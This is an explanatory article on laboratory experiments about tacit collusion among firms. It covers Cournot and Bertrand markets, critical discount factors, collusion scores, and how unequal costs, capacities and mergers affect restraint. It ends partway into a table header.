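# How Unequal Costs, Unequal Capacities and Mergers Affect Collusion in Laboratory Markets

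## What is tacit collusion, and how is it measured in the laboratory?

Firms that share a market can usually earn more in total if they all hold back output or keep prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals do this without communication or agreement, and so keep profits above a competitive benchmark. In explicit collusion, firms communicate to arrange the same restraint, and a group of firms that does so is a cartel. Most countries ban cartels, but tacit collusion leaves no agreement to prosecute (Horstmann, 2016, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*). Competition authorities therefore try to prevent it, for instance by blocking mergers that would make it easier.

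It is hard to establish whether firms in a real market are colluding tacitly. Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019), in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion*, point out that price data are easy to get but cost data usually are not. Without cost data, researchers cannot work out what the competitive price would have been. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets both costs and demand, and so knows the competitive price exactly.

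### Three kinds of market

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, used a simple market in which two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit. It is a Cournot market, meaning that each firm chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. Here, the price is 100 minus the total quantity.

| | Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
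|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 24.75 | 24.75 | 50.50 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| A breaks ranks | 37.13 | 24.75 | 38.13 | 1,378 | 919 |
| Both compete | 33 | 33 | 34 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Price equals cost | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the joint-profit maximum, the combination of outputs that gives the firms the largest total profit. If A expects B to produce 24.75, A does best by producing about 37, which raises A's profit by 153 and lowers B's by 306. B has the same incentive. The static Nash equilibrium ("static" because it concerns a single round) is 33 units each, the only combination at which neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone. Each firm then earns 136 less than at the joint-profit maximum.

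In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices and buyers go to the cheapest firm. In the experiment by Darai and colleagues, 300 simulated buyers each buy one unit. Firms can charge from 0 to 100, have no production costs, and split the buyers if they tie for the lowest price. Their joint profit is highest when they all charge 100. But a firm that drops its price to 99 takes all 300 buyers, its rivals then do better by charging 98, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to zero.

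Undercutting stops much sooner when no firm can serve every buyer. A Bertrand-Edgeworth market is a Bertrand market in which no firm can sell more than its capacity, so higher-priced firms may still sell something. In one version, from Fonseca and Normann's *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (2008), 300 buyers will each pay up to 100 and two firms can supply 201 units each. The lower-priced firm sells 201 units and the other sells to the remaining 99 buyers. Either firm can therefore make 9,900 by charging 100. It will never charge less than about 49, since selling all 201 units at that price earns no more. Between 49 and 100 no single price is stable, because each firm wants to slightly undercut the other. In the static Nash equilibrium, both firms pick their prices at random from that range, and the average price, weighted by sales, is 66.

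### Why repetition can sustain restraint

A firm that meets the same rivals repeatedly can lose future profits by deviating from collusion. Suppose every firm colludes as long as all firms have colluded so far, and plays the static Nash equilibrium forever after the first deviation. Let C be a firm's profit per period while all firms collude, D its profit in the period when it deviates, and P its profit per period under punishment. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight the firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's.

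Keeping to collusion is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D now and P in every later period, or D + δP/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and collusion pays at least as well whenever C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP. Rearranged, that is

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which a firm does better by colluding than by cheating and being punished. It rises when the temptation (D − C) grows or the punishment becomes milder. In the Cournot example it is 153/289, or 0.53. Fonseca and colleagues calculate 0.61 for four firms in the same market and 0.67 for six. In the simple Bertrand market, a firm that cheats takes nearly all the profit and then earns almost nothing, so the critical discount factor is about 1/2 with two firms and 3/4 with four.

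The condition for sustaining collusion must hold for every firm. Equal firms share one critical discount factor, but unequal firms may have different ones, so whether collusion can be sustained depends on the firm with the highest. In theory this is often the largest or most efficient firm, though in several experiments it has been the smaller one.

Even when the condition holds, firms may not collude. Playing static Nash in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many patterns between that and full collusion. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people collude when it is theoretically possible.

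### Inside a typical experiment

The sessions without communication that Fonseca and colleagues ran in Düsseldorf are fairly representative. Each participant played one firm at a computer terminal and faced the same rivals throughout. Written instructions explained demand, costs and profits. In every period, all participants entered a quantity, then saw every firm's quantity, the market price and their own profit. Play lasted for at least 20 periods. After that, a random draw at the end of each period gave a 5/6 chance of another.

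The random stopping rule is there because a known last period undermines restraint, at least on paper. In the last period a cheat has no punishment to fear, so everyone cheats. Restraint in the period before then has nothing to protect either, and the argument runs back to the start. With a random end there is no known last period, and the chance that play continues stands in for the discount factor. At 5/6, or 0.83, it lies well above the critical values for two, four and six firms alike, so the theory permits full collusion in all of these markets. (People also collude in games with a known end, though Horstmann observed prices slipping as the end came near.)

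Participants earn real money, but colluding adds little to their earnings. At the Düsseldorf exchange rate of 2,000 points to the euro, a duopolist who colluded perfectly for the 24 periods played would have made about €14.70, against €13.07 at static Nash. Small stakes are a standard objection to such experiments. Engel (2015) replies in *Tacit Collusion* that the pattern of results has usually held when researchers raised the stakes in related games.

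Two experiments with the same costs and demand can also produce different amounts of collusion if they give firms different feedback. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Information about Competitors' Actions Increase or Decrease Competition*, found that markets became more competitive when firms learned each rival's actions and profits instead of only averages or totals, although one might expect closer monitoring to make collusion easier.

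### Scoring collusion

Prices and profits from different experiments are not comparable as they stand, so researchers convert them into a score. The usual one places the observed result on the line between the two benchmarks:

degree of collusion = (observed − Nash) / (joint-profit maximum − Nash).

A score of zero means static Nash play, and a score of one means perfect collusion. A negative score means that the firms competed harder than in the static Nash equilibrium. Researchers can calculate the score from prices, quantities or profits, and the result depends on which they use. If both firms in the Cournot example produce 30 units, the score is 0.36 when calculated from quantities, because they have moved 36% of the way from the Nash quantity of 33 to the collusive quantity of 24.75. Calculated from profits, it is 0.60, because they have earned 60% of the extra profit that perfect collusion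 would bring.

The choice of the lower benchmark makes a bigger difference. Engel sets it where price equals cost, arguing that consumers already lose out at static Nash. Engel's example is a 1963 experiment by Fouraker and Siegel in which three firms chose quantities. Total output would have been 60 with price equal to cost, 45 at static Nash and 30 at the joint-profit maximum. The groups averaged 48.1, which is 40% collusion on Engel's scale but about minus 21% when measured from static Nash, because they competed harder than they would have at static Nash.

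At least one general finding depends on which benchmark is used. Suetens and Potters, in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (2007), argued from past experiments that price-setters collude more than quantity-setters. Horstmann confirmed this with scores measured from the Nash benchmark, but found the reverse with scores measured from cost. The Nash benchmark seems better for studying collusion, because the cost benchmark also counts the ordinary market power that a few firms have even when they don't hold back from competing.

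### How much the number of firms matters

Among equal firms, tacit collusion is fairly common with two firms, rarer with three, and rare with four or more. Potters and Suetens (2013) summarize the literature the same way in *Oligopoly experiments in the current millennium*. The standard reference is *Two are Few and Four are Many* by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001 working paper; journal version 2004). In their Cournot markets, two firms colluded somewhat, three produced about the Nash quantity, and four or five never colluded. Engel's averages over 657 experimental treatments fall from 56% with two firms to 44% with three and 30% with four. Part of that drop would appear without any collusion, because the static Nash price in a Cournot market moves towards cost as firms are added. The drop from three to four firms is the least certain. In Horstmann's thesis, the Nash-based score did not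 differ significantly between three and four firms, but Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), with more participants, report in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* that collusion falls at each step from two to four.

These results come mostly from sessions of a few dozen periods. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran Cournot markets for far longer. Play was very competitive in the first 50 periods, but later became almost fully collusive in two-firm markets and considerably collusive in three-firm markets. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same pattern in two-firm markets over 1,200 periods, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

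It is also unclear whether the number of firms itself affects collusion. Adding a firm to an ordinary Cournot market makes cheating more profitable relative to colluding. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) redesigned the payoffs so that the profits from colluding, cheating and playing the Nash equilibrium were the same with two, three and four firms. They also relabelled the choices so that no benchmark fell on a conspicuous round number. Group size then had no effect on average output or profit, though the usual effect appeared in their ordinary markets. If incentives explain that effect, inequality between firms could also affect collusion by changing incentives, even when the number of firms stays the same.

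However, the critical discount factor is only a rough gauge of those incentives. Horstmann compared 23 treatment averages with the Friedman index, which is the critical discount factor in another form. The index had almost no correlation (0.005) with the profit score measured from Nash, but a correlation of 0.59 with the score measured from cost.

### Unequal firms and mergers

Firms can differ in their cost of producing a unit (a cost asymmetry), in the most they can sell per period (a capacity asymmetry), or in what they know, for example about a rival's costs or last price (an information asymmetry). These differences affect different parts of the condition for collusion. A firm with low costs earns more by cheating, but also earns more under punishment. A firm's capacity limits how many buyers it can take by cheating, and its rivals' capacities limit how severely they can punish it. A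 firm that cannot see its rivals' prices may not notice cheating in time to punish it.

According to the European Commission's merger guidelines, firms coordinate more easily when they are similar. Engel found no support for this in the pooled experiments. Markets with unequal firms scored only 1.5 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error. But that figure combines all kinds of inequality and comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, so we can infer little from it about any one kind of inequality.

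Mergers bring number and inequality together. Take three firms with a capacity of 134 units each, serving the same 300 buyers as before. If two of them merge, one firm has 268 units and the other 134. There is one competitor fewer, and the two that remain are no longer alike. (A merger of small firms that brings them level with a larger rival is the exception.)

A merger may raise the price for two reasons. A unilateral effect is a price rise that comes from the merged firm's own interest, without collusion. Before the merger, a firm charging 100 while its rivals undercut it would have been left with 32 buyers. The merged firm would be left with 166, so a high price is far more attractive to it, whatever the other firm does. A coordinated effect is a change, caused by the merger, in how easily the remaining firms can collude. In the Airtours case of 2002, European judges ruled that an authority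 blocking a merger on that ground must show that the firms can see whether the others are keeping to the common policy, that they have a lasting reason to keep to it themselves, and that neither outside competitors nor customers could undo it.

Authorities commonly screen mergers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. With shares measured by capacity, the index is 3,333 for the three equal firms, 5,000 for two equal firms and 5,556 for the two unequal firms. It therefore rises when a firm disappears and rises further when the remaining firms are unequal. This makes sense as a warning of unilateral effects, but it may be misleading for coordinated effects, because in the theory that Fonseca and Normann set out to test, the inequality that such a merger creates makes collusion harder.

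## Do firms with unequal costs restrain output less?

Two equal firms that want to collude have an obvious target, which is for each to produce half of what a monopolist would. When one firm has lower costs, they want different prices and different splits of the output, so they may never settle on a target. In experiments, pairs with unequal costs restrain output less than equal pairs. It is less certain which firm is responsible, or why.

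*Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (Mason, Phillips and Nowell, 1992) is the main experiment on this question, and its market is also a convenient example for the theory. Two firms compete in a Cournot market where the price is 4 minus 1/24 of total output. The low-cost firm has no production costs, and the high-cost firm pays 1/2 per unit. In the static Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm produces 36 units and earns 54, the high-cost firm produces 24 units and earns 24, and the price is 1.50.

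### No target suits both firms

The low-cost firm can make each unit for 1/2 less than its rival, so the firms earn the most in total if the high-cost firm closes. The low-cost firm then produces 48 units, charges 2.00 and earns 96, whereas the two firms together earn only 78 at static Nash. But the high-cost firm would agree to close only in return for a side payment, a transfer of money between colluding firms to even out the gains. Any payment between 24 and 42 would leave both firms better off than at static Nash.

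Competition law typically forbids such payments, and firms that never communicate can hardly arrange them. Some illegal cartels have made them anyway. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) gives the example of dairies in Florida that compensated each other for not bidding on school milk contracts. *Competition vs. Collusion with asymmetric costs in Cournot Duopoly* (Lechner, 2017) works through Richard Schmalensee's 1987 model, in which two firms can collude without such payments by setting output quotas, dividing the market so that each is a monopolist in its own part, or cutting output by the same proportion.

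If both firms stay open and sell at one price, the best they can do is to reach the Pareto frontier. This is the set of outcomes at which neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, find it by fixing one firm's profit and looking for the price that gives the other firm the most. In the example, a low-cost firm that is to earn π at a price of p must sell π/p units. Buyers want 24(4 − p) units in all. The high-cost firm sells the rest and makes p − 1/2 on each, so its profit is

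[24(4 − p) − π/p] × (p − 1/2),

and the frontier consists of the largest values that this expression can take as p varies, one for each π. At one end of the frontier the low-cost firm is alone in the market, charging 2.00 and earning 96. At the other end the high-cost firm is alone, charging 2.25 and earning 73.5. Both firms do better than at static Nash only on a short stretch in between, where the price is roughly 2.10 to 2.13 and total output is about 45 instead of 60.

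Even within that range, a price change that raises one firm's profit lowers the other's. At a price of 2.10, the low-cost firm earns 63.5 and the high-cost firm earns 24.6, barely more than its Nash profit. At 2.125, the high-cost firm earns 31.7 and the low-cost firm earns 54.2, which is barely more than its own Nash profit. Every price in that range is above 2.00, the low-cost firm's monopoly price. Harrington (1991) derived the same result for a bargain between firms with different costs in *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel*.

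Bishop showed in 1960 that this frontier curves inwards when costs differ. Any shared price differs from the price that suits at least one of the firms best, so some profit is lost. The firms could do slightly better by taking turns as monopolist. Equal turns would not work in the example, because the low-cost firm would average 48 per period, less than its Nash profit of 54. If the low-cost firm took three turns in every five, it would average 57.6 and the high-cost firm 29.4, and both would gain. Two strangers seem unlikely to arrive at that pattern without communicating.

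### Which firm has more reason to cheat

Cutting output by the same proportion is simpler and may seem fair, but the firms still disagree slightly about how much to cut. In the example, the low-cost firm does best if both cut to 80% of their Nash output, and the high-cost firm does best if both cut to 70%.

| | Output (low-cost, high-cost) | Price | Profit (low-cost, high-cost) | Critical discount factor (low-cost, high-cost) |
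|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash | 36.0, 24.0 | 1.50 | 54.0, 24.0 | – |
| Both at 80% | 28.8, 19.2 | 2.00 | 57.6, 28.8 | 0.52, 0.38 |
| Both at 70% | 25.2, 16.8 | 2.25 | 56.7, 29.4 | 0.76, 0.55 |

At both targets, the low-cost firm needs a higher discount factor than the high-cost firm to keep to the agreement. With the cut to 80%, the low-cost firm gains 3.8 by cheating for one period, then loses 3.6 in every later period if its rival returns to static Nash for good. The high-cost firm gains only 2.9 by cheating and then loses 4.8 per period. Because the low-cost firm gains more from cheating and loses less afterwards, theorists usually regard it as the firm more likely to break an agreement.

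That conclusion depends on how the firms split the output. At the frontier price of 2.10, where the low-cost firm produces about 30 units and the high-cost firm about 15, the critical discount factors are 0.31 for the low-cost firm and 0.91 for the high-cost firm. The high-cost firm, which gets the worse deal, is now the harder one to keep in the agreement. Mason (2018) uses this point in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* to argue that when firms are too impatient for full collusion, the most restrictive arrangement both would keep to gives the low-cost firm more than its Nash share of the output. If the high-cost firm insists on a more equal division, the firms may restrain output very little.

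The conclusion also depends on the form of punishment. Miklós-Thal found that, when firms set prices, the low-cost firm has less to fear from punishment only under the usual assumption that firms respond to cheating by returning to the static Nash equilibrium. Its rivals could punish it more severely by cutting their prices to its cost, so that it earned nothing. With such punishments, some collusion is possible at the same discount factor as among equal firms, although outcomes on the Pareto frontier are still harder to sustain. If side payments are also possible, unequal costs generally make collusion easier, because the firms gain more by moving production to the cheaper plant. These results matter for organised cartels, but participants in a laboratory without communication would have to discover the whole scheme by trial and error.

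### The 1992 experiment

Mason and colleagues compared 19 pairs in which both firms had low costs, 21 pairs in which both had high costs, and 25 mixed pairs. Including both kinds of equal pairs helps separate the effect of unequal costs from the effect of high costs.

Participants sat in two rooms, each paired throughout with the same anonymous person in the other room. In every period they wrote a quantity on a slip of paper, a monitor carried the slips between the rooms, and they looked up their earnings in a table. The experiment lasted at least 35 periods, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each period. Anyone who ran out of money had to leave, which would give the other participant a monopoly. A low-cost participant could have bankrupted a high-cost rival without making a loss, but nobody did.

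The mixed pairs colluded less than the equal pairs and took longer to settle down. The critical discount factors do not explain this. The chance of continuing was 0.8, above both the 0.52 that mixed pairs needed for a joint cut to 80% and the 0.76 they needed for a cut to 70%. The low-cost firm's condition would have failed only if both firms had cut output below about 68%, which neither would want to do. In the first 34 periods, the next period was certain to take place. In theory, mixed pairs could therefore have restrained output as easily as low-cost pairs, which needed 0.53 for full collusion.

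Mason later reanalyzed the data to see what each type of firm had done, estimating how a participant's output depended on both firms' outputs in the three previous periods and then calculating the level at which the outputs would settle.

| | Nash output | Estimated long-run output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm in a low-cost pair | 32 | 29.2 | 0.9 |
| Low-cost firm in a mixed pair | 36 | 33.2 | 2.0 |
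| High-cost firm in a mixed pair | 24 | 24.5 | 4.3 |

The low-cost pairs moved about a third of the way from the Nash output of 32 to the collusive output of 24. The standard error is 0.9, so this restraint is unlikely to be due to chance. In the mixed pairs, total output settled at 57.7, only 4% below the Nash total of 60. *On Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries* (Mason, 2019) presents the same data as a model of large and small countries that limit emissions, and describes the mixed pairs' total as indistinguishable from static Nash.

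Mason also concludes that the small producer spoils the collusion, since the low-cost firm produced nearly three units less than its Nash output and the high-cost firm slightly more, but the estimates are too imprecise to support this. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, which for the high-cost firm means between 16 and 33 units. That range includes the 19.2 units it would have produced if it had joined in a cut to 80% of Nash output. The low-cost firm's reduction is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could well be due to chance. The finding that mixed pairs stayed close to static Nash is better supported than any claim about which firm kept them there.

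If we take the estimates at face value, the high-cost firm behaved roughly like any firm that considers only the current period. It produced 24.5 units, and its most profitable output in a single round against a rival producing 33.2 is 25.4. The low-cost firm held back slightly, and producing 33.2 units instead of its own best reply reduced its profit by about half a percent. It gained nothing from this restraint. At these outputs it earns 53.0, slightly less than at static Nash, while the high-cost firm earns 26.8, almost three more than at static Nash. This leaves unexplained why the high-cost participants did not hold back too once their rivals had done so a little.

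Fischer and Normann's later *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (2019) supports the broader result. In its treatments without communication, firms with unequal costs also essentially played the static Nash equilibrium.

### Does it help to know what the other firm earns?

A participant who knows only their own earnings cannot tell how a joint output cut would affect the other firm's earnings, or whether a proposed division is fair. In *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, Mason and Phillips (1997) compared markets in which both participants knew how profitable each firm was with markets in which each knew only how profitable their own firm was.

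Firms with equal costs colluded more when they knew each other's profits. (Feedback about rivals had the opposite effect in the experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, but their markets had more than two firms.) In the mixed pairs, total output was the same with and without this information, but the low-cost firm produced a larger share of it when both firms knew each other's profits. This shift saved some production costs, 1/2 per unit if costs were as in the 1992 experiment, but did not raise the price for buyers.

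So ignorance of the rival's position cannot be the main reason mixed pairs fail to collude. When firms can see each other's profits, two equal firms can tell that the same output cut is best for both, but the firms in a mixed pair can tell that they want different things.

### Can the low-cost firm take the lead?

A low-cost firm might try to impose a division rather than wait for its rival to accept one. If it can act as a Stackelberg leader, committing to a large output before the rival chooses, the rival's most profitable reply is to produce less. This leader expands its output, so it isn't colluding, but its success would show that a cost advantage brings bargaining power.

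In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) let each firm either commit to an output immediately, without knowing what the other was doing, or wait until it had seen whether the other had committed and to what. The price was 30 minus total output, and unit costs were 6 and 8. If the firms choose simultaneously, the static Nash outputs are 9 for the low-cost firm and 7 for the high-cost firm. If the low-cost firm leads, it should produce 13 and its rival 5. If the high-cost firm leads, it should produce 10 and its rival 7.

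If both firms try to lead, with the low-cost firm committing to an output of 13 and the high-cost firm to 10, they earn 13 and −10 rather than the 72 and 42 they would earn if both waited. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens argued in 1999 that the low-cost firm should emerge as leader because commitment is less risky for it.

The low-cost firm led in only 94 of 300 cases. The high-cost firm led in 53, and both firms chose at the same time in the other 153. Low-cost firms committed early 201 times. They then produced 8.99 units on average, almost exactly their Nash output, and chose the leader's output of 13 only 16 times. High-cost firms committed early 160 times and then produced 8.26 units on average, more than their Nash output of 7.

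The experiment's design limits what this implies for collusion. Participants met a new partner in every round, so they could not build trust or punish cheating. The stakes were also small. When both firms committed early, a firm could have raised its profit by 12.5% by waiting and then giving the best reply, which would have added about 35 pence to a participant's total payment.

In a control treatment where firms chose at the same time, average outputs were 8.58 and 7.25, again close to static Nash. Fonseca and colleagues contrast this with the 1992 experiment, where they say total output averaged above the Nash level, but Mason's long-run estimate for the mixed pairs is slightly below it. Both could be right if the mixed pairs overproduced early on and cut output later. Still, the disagreement is another reason not to give much weight to small departures from static Nash in the 1992 data.

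### Why might the high-cost firm refuse to cut back?

One possibility is that people dislike unequal payoffs. Mason models this by assuming that participants care about their own profit minus a fraction γ of the gap between the two profits. A low-cost participant then dislikes being ahead and produces less, while a high-cost participant dislikes being behind and produces more. With γ at 0.1, a fairly mild dislike, the low-cost participant's static Nash output in the 1992 market falls from 36 to 33 and the high-cost participant's rises from 24 to 27.

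Even a small concern about inequality makes the high-cost firm the harder one to keep in a collusive agreement. With this concern, the high-cost firm does better in the static Nash equilibrium, so it has less to lose if collusion breaks down, while the low-cost firm has more to lose. For a joint cut to 80%, the low-cost firm's critical discount factor falls from 0.52 to 0.27 and the high-cost firm's rises from 0.38 to 0.79. The 1992 pairs, whose continuation chance was 0.8, would then only just be able to sustain this cut.

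This would explain Mason's estimates, but other evidence counts against it. The instructions that Mason reprints describe a table of the participant's own earnings and mention no table of the other's. If participants had no other information, those with high costs may not have known that they were earning less. In the experiment by Mason and Phillips, some participants did know, and resentment should have led the high-cost firms among them to claim a larger share of the output, but their share was smaller.

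The experiment on committing first supports the same conclusion. In earlier versions with equal costs, followers often punished a leader who produced a lot by producing more than their own best reply, even though this reduced their own profits. Fonseca and colleagues found little of this when costs differed, and suggest that people mind inequality less when it comes from costs that neither of them chose. However, when the leader produced 12 or 13 units, followers produced about two units more than their best reply, though this finding is based on only 11 cases.

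Mason also suggests that small sellers might be less patient. This could be true of real companies, for instance if small ones are short of cash. But in the laboratory all participants faced the same chance that play would continue, and there is no obvious reason why those who happened to play a high-cost firm would have been less patient. The high-cost firm's critical discount factor for the cut to 80% is 0.38, so with a continuation chance of 0.8, impatience would rule out the cut only if a participant valued money from the next period at less than half as much as money now.

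Slower learning is harder to rule out. James Friedman, a game theorist, suggested in 1983 that a high-cost firm may need longer to see what it could gain by cutting output. The mixed pairs did take longer to settle, but Mason found no sign in the estimates that high-cost participants in particular were slow. In *Do short-term laboratory experiments provide valid descriptions of long-term economic interactions?*, Normann, Requate and Waichman (2013) gave participants much more time to think by running Cournot duopolies over the internet for more than a month, with one decision a day. They compared these with sessions that fitted the same number of decisions into an hour or two. Behaviour in the two formats was the same for equal firms and only slightly different for unequal ones.

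However, giving subjects more time per decision does not show how they would behave if they made more decisions. The 1992 sessions lasted at most 46 periods, and even the equal firms in the experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues needed longer than that to learn to collude. Mixed pairs might also learn to collude if they played for several hundred periods.

The remaining explanation is that unequal firms have no obvious division to settle on. Miklós-Thal lists this among the standard reasons why unequal costs hinder collusion. In the 1992 market, a low-cost pair could simply aim for 24 units each. A mixed pair could choose between several rules, all of them reasonable:

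| Rule | Output (low-cost, high-cost) | Profit (low-cost, high-cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut to 80% of Nash output | 28.8, 19.2 | 57.6, 28.8 |
| Both gain the same amount over Nash | 27.6, 17.6 | 58.4, 28.4 |
| Both gain the same percentage over Nash | 28.7, 16.7 | 60.5, 26.9 |
| Low-cost firm is monopolist three periods in five | 48 or 0, 0 or 42 | 57.6, 29.4 |
| Both earn the same | 19.2, 25.0 | 41.5, 41.5 |

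Equal profits, perhaps the most natural idea of fairness, would leave the low-cost firm worse off than at static Nash. Every other rule in the table benefits both firms. Profits differ little between these rules compared with what the firms earn, but the gains over static Nash are also small, so the choice of rule matters a good deal to the high-cost firm. It earns 2.9 more than at static Nash if both firms gain the same percentage, and 4.8 more if both cut to 80%.

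The participants had to agree on one of these rules by exchanging numbers. A low-cost participant who cut output from 36 units to 33 may have meant to invite a joint cut, but the high-cost participant could just as well have taken it for an experiment, a mistake or an acceptance of a smaller share. A high-cost participant who was unsure would have lost little by choosing the most profitable reply for the current period, and on average high-cost participants did roughly that.

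This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. It accounts for the 1997 result that information about profits helped equal pairs but not mixed ones, and it doesn't require high-cost participants to be envious, impatient or slow. It also doesn't hold the high-cost firm responsible, and the margins of error in the 1992 data are so wide that neither type of firm may be more responsible than the other.

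## Do unequal costs also lower prices when sellers compete on price?

To collude, two firms that set quantities have to settle on a total and on how to divide it. Firms that set prices for the same product have less to settle, because buyers usually split evenly between sellers that charge the same price. So if unequal pairs in Cournot markets collude less because they have no obvious way to divide output, unequal costs should matter less in Bertrand markets. One experiment found that unequal costs did not reduce collusion in Bertrand markets, but others found that they did. The shape of the firms' costs probably explains much of the difference.

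Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, found no evidence that pairs of sellers with equal costs colluded more than pairs with unequal costs. If anything, prices and profits were higher when costs were unequal. Costs were convex, meaning that each extra unit cost more to make than the one before. According to Orland (2025), in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, one treatment had equal costs, two had different degrees of inequality, and fixed pairs played for 40 periods.

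### Why rising costs allow many prices

In a simple Bertrand market, undercutting is profitable because the extra buyers cost little to serve. When unit costs rise with output, a firm that undercuts may attract more buyers than it can serve at a profit, and in these experiments it has to serve them all. *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) gives an example in which buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p, and producing q units costs q²/2. If both firms charge 4, each sells 3 units and earns 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. A firm that charges slightly less sells 6 units, but its costs quadruple to 18 and its profit falls to about 6.

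| Price both firms charge | Profit of each firm | Profit from slightly undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | −16 |
| 3.33 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 4.29 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 6.00 | 10 | 16 |

Every price from 2 to 4.29 is a static Nash equilibrium. A firm that raised its price would sell nothing, and a firm that cut it would earn no more. Dastidar proved in 1995 that price competition with rising costs generally has a range of equilibrium prices. Joint profit in the example is highest at a price of 6, but undercutting is profitable there, so the firms can hold that price only if they care about later periods.

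A high price is therefore weaker evidence of collusion here than in other markets. At 4.29, each firm earns more than four-fifths of what it would earn at the joint-profit maximum, even without a threat of punishment to hold the price up. The usual collusion score also depends on which static Nash price is used as the baseline. A price of 4 scores 0.5 against the lowest and about minus 0.17 against the highest.

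Participants seem to choose between these prices partly by how safe they are. Abbink and Brandts ran such markets with two, three or four identical firms in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs* (2008). Pairs often reached the joint-profit maximum, but many markets settled at a price of 24, which was the most common price with three or four firms. Andersson and colleagues point out that 24 was the lowest static Nash price at which a firm would not make a loss if it served every buyer alone. In their own example, that price is 3.33. They show that it is the only one that remains when each firm is slightly unsure what the other will charge, and report that prices in Argenton and Müller's equal-cost markets also tended toward the corresponding price.

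### What unequal costs change in such a market

Suppose one firm's costs in the example double to q². When it shares the buyers, it now loses money at any price below 3.33, and it gains by undercutting only at prices above 6. The low-cost firm's limits are still 2 and 4.29. The static Nash prices are those within both firms' limits, from 3.33 to 4.29.

The mixed pair thus has fewer static Nash prices than two low-cost firms, because it lacks the lowest ones. It also has fewer than two high-cost firms, whose Nash prices run from 3.33 to 6, because it lacks the highest ones. Unequal costs could therefore help a pair to coordinate, and could raise the average price, without any increase in collusion. How much they raise the price depends on which equal pair the mixed pair is compared with. Argenton and Müller had only one equal-cost treatment, whereas Mason and colleagues had both kinds of equal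 pair in 1992.

The firms in the mixed pair also have more closely aligned interests than their Cournot counterparts did. When the price rises from 3.33 to 4.29, the low-cost firm's profit rises from 5.6 to 8.2 and the high-cost firm's from 0 to 4.1. Both keep gaining until the price reaches 6. Their interests conflict only between 6 and 6.67, because the high-cost firm prefers a slightly higher price.

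In theory, collusion at a price of 6 is nevertheless harder for the mixed pair. Two low-cost firms can punish cheating by charging 2, which leaves both with no profit, and their critical discount factor is then 0.38. In the mixed pair, the low-cost firm still earns 5.6 at the lowest static Nash price of 3.33, so its critical discount factor rises to 0.57. The high-cost firm has nothing to gain by undercutting at 6, so whether the agreement holds again depends on the low-cost firm.

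A known last period would not rule out collusion in these markets, as it does in markets with only one static Nash equilibrium. Two low-cost firms could charge 6 in every period but the last, then charge 4.29 if nobody had cheated or 2 if somebody had. A firm that cheats at 6 gains 6 but loses 8.2 in the last period. The mixed pair could do the same, but would need three closing periods instead of one, because the low-cost firm loses only 2.6 in each. With 40 periods, that is a small disadvantage, perhaps too small for participants to notice.

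In the 2009 working paper of the same title, Argenton and Müller also varied whether participants had full information about profits. Full information made no difference in markets with equal costs, but in markets with unequal costs it raised the average price and helped prices settle sooner. In Cournot markets, by contrast, Mason and Phillips had found that such information helped only pairs with equal costs to collude.

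The two results may be consistent. In a price-setting market with equal costs, participants can already infer the other's profit from their own. With unequal costs they cannot, and a low-cost participant who is content with a price of 3.33 may not realise that the rival is earning nothing. The information then leads both firms towards a higher price, whereas in the Cournot market it revealed that they wanted different things.

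### Constant unit costs give the opposite result

When unit costs are constant, the low-cost firm has no reason to share the market. It can charge the high-cost firm's unit cost, or just below it, and make all the sales, because its rival cannot match that price at a profit. This standard static Nash prediction does not depend on the size of the cost gap. Dugar and Mitra, in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition* (2009 working paper; journal version 2016), tested it in three games that differed only in the low-cost firm's unit cost, so the predicted price was the same in each. Average market prices were further above the prediction when the cost gap was smaller.

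The 2016 version accounts for this with a quantal response model, which assumes that people make mistakes but make costly ones less often, and that they expect others to do the same. In the standard prediction, the high-cost firm sells nothing whether it charges its own cost or more, so it loses nothing by charging more, and some participants will. The low-cost firm must then decide whether to risk losing the sale by charging a higher price.

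A hypothetical example helps show why the gap matters. Suppose the high-cost firm's unit cost is 50 and every buyer will pay up to 100. A low-cost firm that charges 50 is almost certain to sell. If it charges 60, it earns 10 more per unit but sells only if its rival charges more than 60.

| Low-cost firm's unit cost | Its profit per unit at a price of 50 | Chance of selling at which charging 60 pays as well | Its critical discount factor for sharing the buyers at 100 |
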